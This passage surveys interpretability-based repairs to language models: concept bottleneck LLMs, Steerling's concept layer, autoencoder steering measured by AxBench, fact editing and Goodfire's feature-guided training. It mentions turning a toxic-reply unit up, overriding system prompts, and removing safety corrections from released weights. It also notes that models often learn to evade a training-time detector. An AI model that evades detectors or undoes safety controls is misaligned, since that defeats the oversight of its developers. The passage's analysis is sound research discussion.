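*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the concept bottleneck model to text. Its classifiers sort reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries using 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. ChatGPT proposed the concepts for each dataset, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.

Asking a language model about every concept in every text would have taken about 267 million queries for one of the datasets. Sun and colleagues instead used a sentence-embedding model, E, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The label for concept cⱼ in text x is

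score = E(cⱼ) · E(x).

Labelling their largest datasets this way took about 1.6 hours. They then set a score to zero if it was negative or if ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a class other than the text's own. This correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average. The finished classifiers were within 0.6 points of an ordinary network on all four datasets, and slightly better on two.

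The correction has the same problem as the ImageNet labels described earlier, because it uses the right answer to adjust the concept labels. A positive review that calls a restaurant "overpriced but worth it" gets a zero for "overpriced", so the unit with that name learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall".

Sun and colleagues tested a permanent edit that switched this unit off, reasoning that people disagree about what is overpriced. The model's verdict on 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) complained about the price, so the edit apparently also changed the verdict on 564 that did not. Even among the 79%, some new verdicts may be wrong, because a customer who complained about the price may also have disliked the food.

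These classifiers use only the concepts, but a few hundred concepts can't determine the next word of an arbitrary text, so the version that generates text also has unnamed units. To limit leakage, Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units, and trained those units to make its predictions fail. They steered the model by setting the unit for the wanted concept to 100 and the others to 0, then used another classifier to evaluate the resulting text. The table also gives the text's perplexity under a standard language model. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

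| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Steering success | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success without the training against leakage | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity of an ordinary model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Without the training against leakage, the film model did little better than chance. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity too small to matter, though perplexity roughly doubled on Yelp reviews. The main limit is the concept vocabulary. A model with four named concepts has none for "extended warranty", and adding one requires labelling texts and retraining the model.

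They also trained a chatbot with units for harmful requests and toxic replies. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its replies followed the setting about 91% of the time. An operator can turn the toxic-reply unit up as well as down, so someone who wants harmful output can also use it.

### Steerling and its 33,000 concepts

The company Guide Labs has built named concepts into a larger general-purpose model. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model has eight billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens. It has about 33,000 concepts that it learned from labels, about 100,000 more that it discovered for itself, and a residual path for everything else. The concepts affect the output through a linear formula, which one can write as

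score(w) = Σⱼ aⱼ (eⱼ · u_w) + r_w,

where w is a possible next token, aⱼ is how active concept j is, eⱼ is the concept's vector, u_w is the token's vector and r_w is the residual's contribution. Suppose "landlord" gets 3 points from a concept for tenancy law, 1 from other concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Switching off the tenancy concept lowers its score from 4.5 to 1.5. The engineer can calculate this exactly, but not what the model will write instead, because each new word affects the following ones.

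On held-out text, over 84% of the contribution to the scores came from concepts, and the rest came from the residual, which bypasses them. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, whose meanings nobody chose, so the share from human-specified concepts must be smaller. A discovered concept could also raise the score for "landlord", keeping the model on the topic after someone has switched off the named concept.

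Steerling did better on average across seven benchmarks than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two older models that took more computation to train. This is encouraging, but only a comparison with an otherwise identical model without the concepts would show how much they reduce accuracy.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested steering on the model Steerling at Guide Labs, using 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. As scored by a language model, expression of the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while text quality fell 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371. If the scale ends at 2, the steered texts still scored less than half the maximum for expressing the concept. Nguyen did not compare steering with simply asking for the topic, though Steerling is a base model and has not been trained to follow instructions.

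Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies the method to harmful requests. An engineer can suppress the concepts behind a harmful reply, or copy the pattern of concepts from "I cannot help with that" and impose it on the model. This reduced the share of test prompts that produced harmful output from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs reports that this worked better than training on 10,000 corrective examples, but the model trained on those examples was a version of Llama, a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

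The 29% figure also measures only efficacy. A model that answered every question with "I cannot help with that" would score 0%, so judging the method also requires knowing how often the controlled model refuses harmless requests. Guide Labs does not report this rate and says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

Before making a correction, Guide Labs also searches the training data for passages similar to the harmful output. When the output was instructions for a smoke bomb, the search found similar guides. This may help a developer choose what to leave out of the next training run, but similarity alone doesn't prove that a passage caused the output.

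### Naming the features of a finished model

Most language models have no concept layer, so researchers look for concepts in them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector h as a sum,

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

where b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a fixed direction called a feature, and zⱼ is how active that feature is. There are far more features than numbers in h, but training keeps most of them at zero by minimising

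|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of active features).

In one autoencoder used for Google's Gemma 2, only about ten of 131,000 features are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person would recognise.

To steer the model, an engineer sets one feature, f, to a chosen value α and keeps whatever part of h the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The new vector is

h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f,

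so the edit just adds a multiple of one direction. To stop the shop's assistant from selling warranties, an engineer would look for a feature that is active when it does so and set it to zero.

In a concept bottleneck model, training pushes each unit to match its name. An autoencoder's features start without names, and another language model usually guesses a name for each one after reading passages in which that feature is active. A feature named "warranties" might respond to any legal small print, or it might be active whenever warranties come up but have no influence on whether the model being studied mentions them.

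### What AxBench measured

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both possibilities on two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of named features. One test asked how well each method detects a concept in a text. The other asked it to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was

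score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer that scores zero on any of the three scores zero overall. In the table, guessing would give a detection score of 0.5. LoRA, which SonoEdit also tested, is a form of further training that takes little compute. The "difference of averages" is the average internal vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it.

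| Method | Steering, out of 2 | Detection, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Full further training (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, by its catalogue name | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

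A written request for the concept scored more than five times as high as the autoencoder feature with that name. A simple count of the words in a text also detected concepts much better than the features did, scoring 0.914. For the last row, Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. Detection improved greatly but steering did not, so a feature can detect a concept well and still be poor at steering the model towards it.

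Steering also had a side effect. With every steering method, the harder Wu and colleagues pushed, the less well the model followed its instructions.

Wu and colleagues blame some of the poor results on the catalogue's names, which tend to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation with posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by how well a feature's activity predicted each tag, then kept the 50 best pairs per forum. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score of about 0.6 on the same model in several forums, but prompting was still better.

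When Jørgensen and Hansen used randomly chosen features with their catalogue names, their results largely agreed with AxBench, so the better scores came from choosing and naming the features differently. The selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their catalogue names. This dependence on selection makes the result less useful for repairs, because the 50 best pairs in a forum are topics that the model happens to represent cleanly, and someone who has to fix a fault can't choose its topic. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products.

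### Editing a stored fact

The returns policy needs a different kind of repair because the fault is one wrong fact rather than too much of a topic. Methods such as ROME, the rank-one edit that damaged the speech synthesiser described earlier, were designed for this. They treat a layer as a store in which the vector for a subject retrieves facts about it, and change the weights so that the vector retrieves a new fact.

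*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that these edits succeeded in only 38.5% of cases under realistic conditions, compared with the 96.8% that earlier work had reported. The main reason was that earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words as it predicted each word of the answer, so an early mistake could not affect the rest.

An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. If a model is edited to reflect a company's move of its head office from Lyon to Turin, its answers should also place the company in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested this with about 5,000 edits. The editing methods often failed to carry the change through, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models on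 questions that combine several facts, such as who is married to the British prime minister after an edit has changed who holds the office. The models could usually repeat the new fact but failed badly on these questions. A method that kept the new facts in an external store and looked them up while answering did much better.

This is probably because a model learns "based in Lyon" and "based in France" from many separate sentences, so changing the weights behind one may not affect the other. When the new fact is in the prompt, the model can reason from it as it can from any other text there. For the shop, an edit might correct the assistant's answer to "How long do I have to return this?" but leave it accepting a return on day 20.

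Many edits in sequence cause more damage. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited models repeatedly with ROME and MEMIT. The models lost earlier edits and some of their other abilities, first gradually and then abruptly. Yang and colleagues found that the methods they tested failed drastically by 1,000 edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this damage by restricting each change to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, as SonoEdit does. All these experiments used models that are small by the standards of 2026, so the point of collapse may differ in newer ones. A shop that keeps its product information in a document collection can update 1,000 entries without risking this damage to the model.

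### Should developers design models to be edited?

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting networks, argues in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that developers should use named features during training, not only to repair a model afterwards. It describes current practice as guess-and-check, because developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. Each training example also teaches several things at once. In Goodfire's illustration, a model trained on mathematical solutions written in pirate speech gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate.

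Goodfire uses an autoencoder to split up what an example would teach. The effect on feature j is the average over the text of

zⱼ (dⱼ · g),

where g is the gradient, which tells the training program how to change the model's internal vector. A user might say "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate". A program would then find the features with pirate-related names and keep them out of the update, while the mathematics went through. Simply deleting those directions doesn't work, because the network finds another way to learn the same habit. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem.

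This could let further training repair a model much more locally. Goodfire concedes that ordinary methods could solve the pirate example, such as by training on pairs of solutions with and without the accent, and that its present techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours. It also reports training a model to make fewer false statements. A probe on a frozen copy of the model detected these statements and supplied the reward, and it could still detect them in the trained model. This is promising because models often learn to evade a detector during training instead of changing their behaviour.

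The method depends on the features' names, which AxBench showed can be poor. If the feature called "pirate" also responds to sea stories, the model will also learn less from them. Labelled examples produced much better detectors in AxBench, but someone has to collect them for each fault, which is part of the work Goodfire hopes to avoid.

Nguyen argues that models should be editable because the alternatives are blunt. Users can override a system prompt with clever wording, and examples in a prompt take up space. Further training changes weights throughout the model, so suppressing one behaviour can damage another without obvious signs. Even modest changes may need thousands of training examples.

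AxBench contradicts the last point, at least for simple changes. Its further training used 72 example answers per concept, which another language model wrote for less than a cent in total, and it steered far better than the autoencoder. Preventing harmful replies is surely harder than adding a topic, so it may need the thousands of examples.

The counterargument is that people can already control a model with a one-sentence prompt. Prompts can also cover far more than 33,000 concepts, because a person can describe any fault in words. On AxBench, prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger, while autoencoder steering scored about 0.16 on both. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train these models to follow instructions, which gives prompts an advantage that a feature can hardly match. As long as developers keep improving instruction-following, prompts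 should keep getting more effective without anyone designing a special layer.

But AxBench measures only how well a method adds a concept. Many corrections, including the one for the warranty, require removing something. Guide Labs tested removal but not against a prompt, so there is no direct comparison for removal. Prompts also become less reliable as they grow, as happened with the speech language models when their lists included 250 irrelevant words. A shop with hundreds of corrections would do better to put them in a document collection and retrieve the few relevant to each question.

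The ordinary repairs look sufficient for the shop. Correcting the returns policy in the collection lets the model reason from the new limit, and a line in the prompt may well stop the sales talk about warranties. If it doesn't, a filter can catch what remains. AxBench's detection scores suggest that a good filter for a single topic is easy to build.

The case for a built-in concept layer is stronger when the user is trying to defeat the correction. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb can try to persuade the model to ignore its system prompt but can't directly set the values in Steerling's concept layer. However, the user can't change filters or undo further training either, and a concept layer that still allowed harmful output on 29% of test prompts would have to be combined with these methods. Guide Labs has released Steerling's weights, so anyone who runs a copy can remove the correction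 or turn the suppressed concepts back up.
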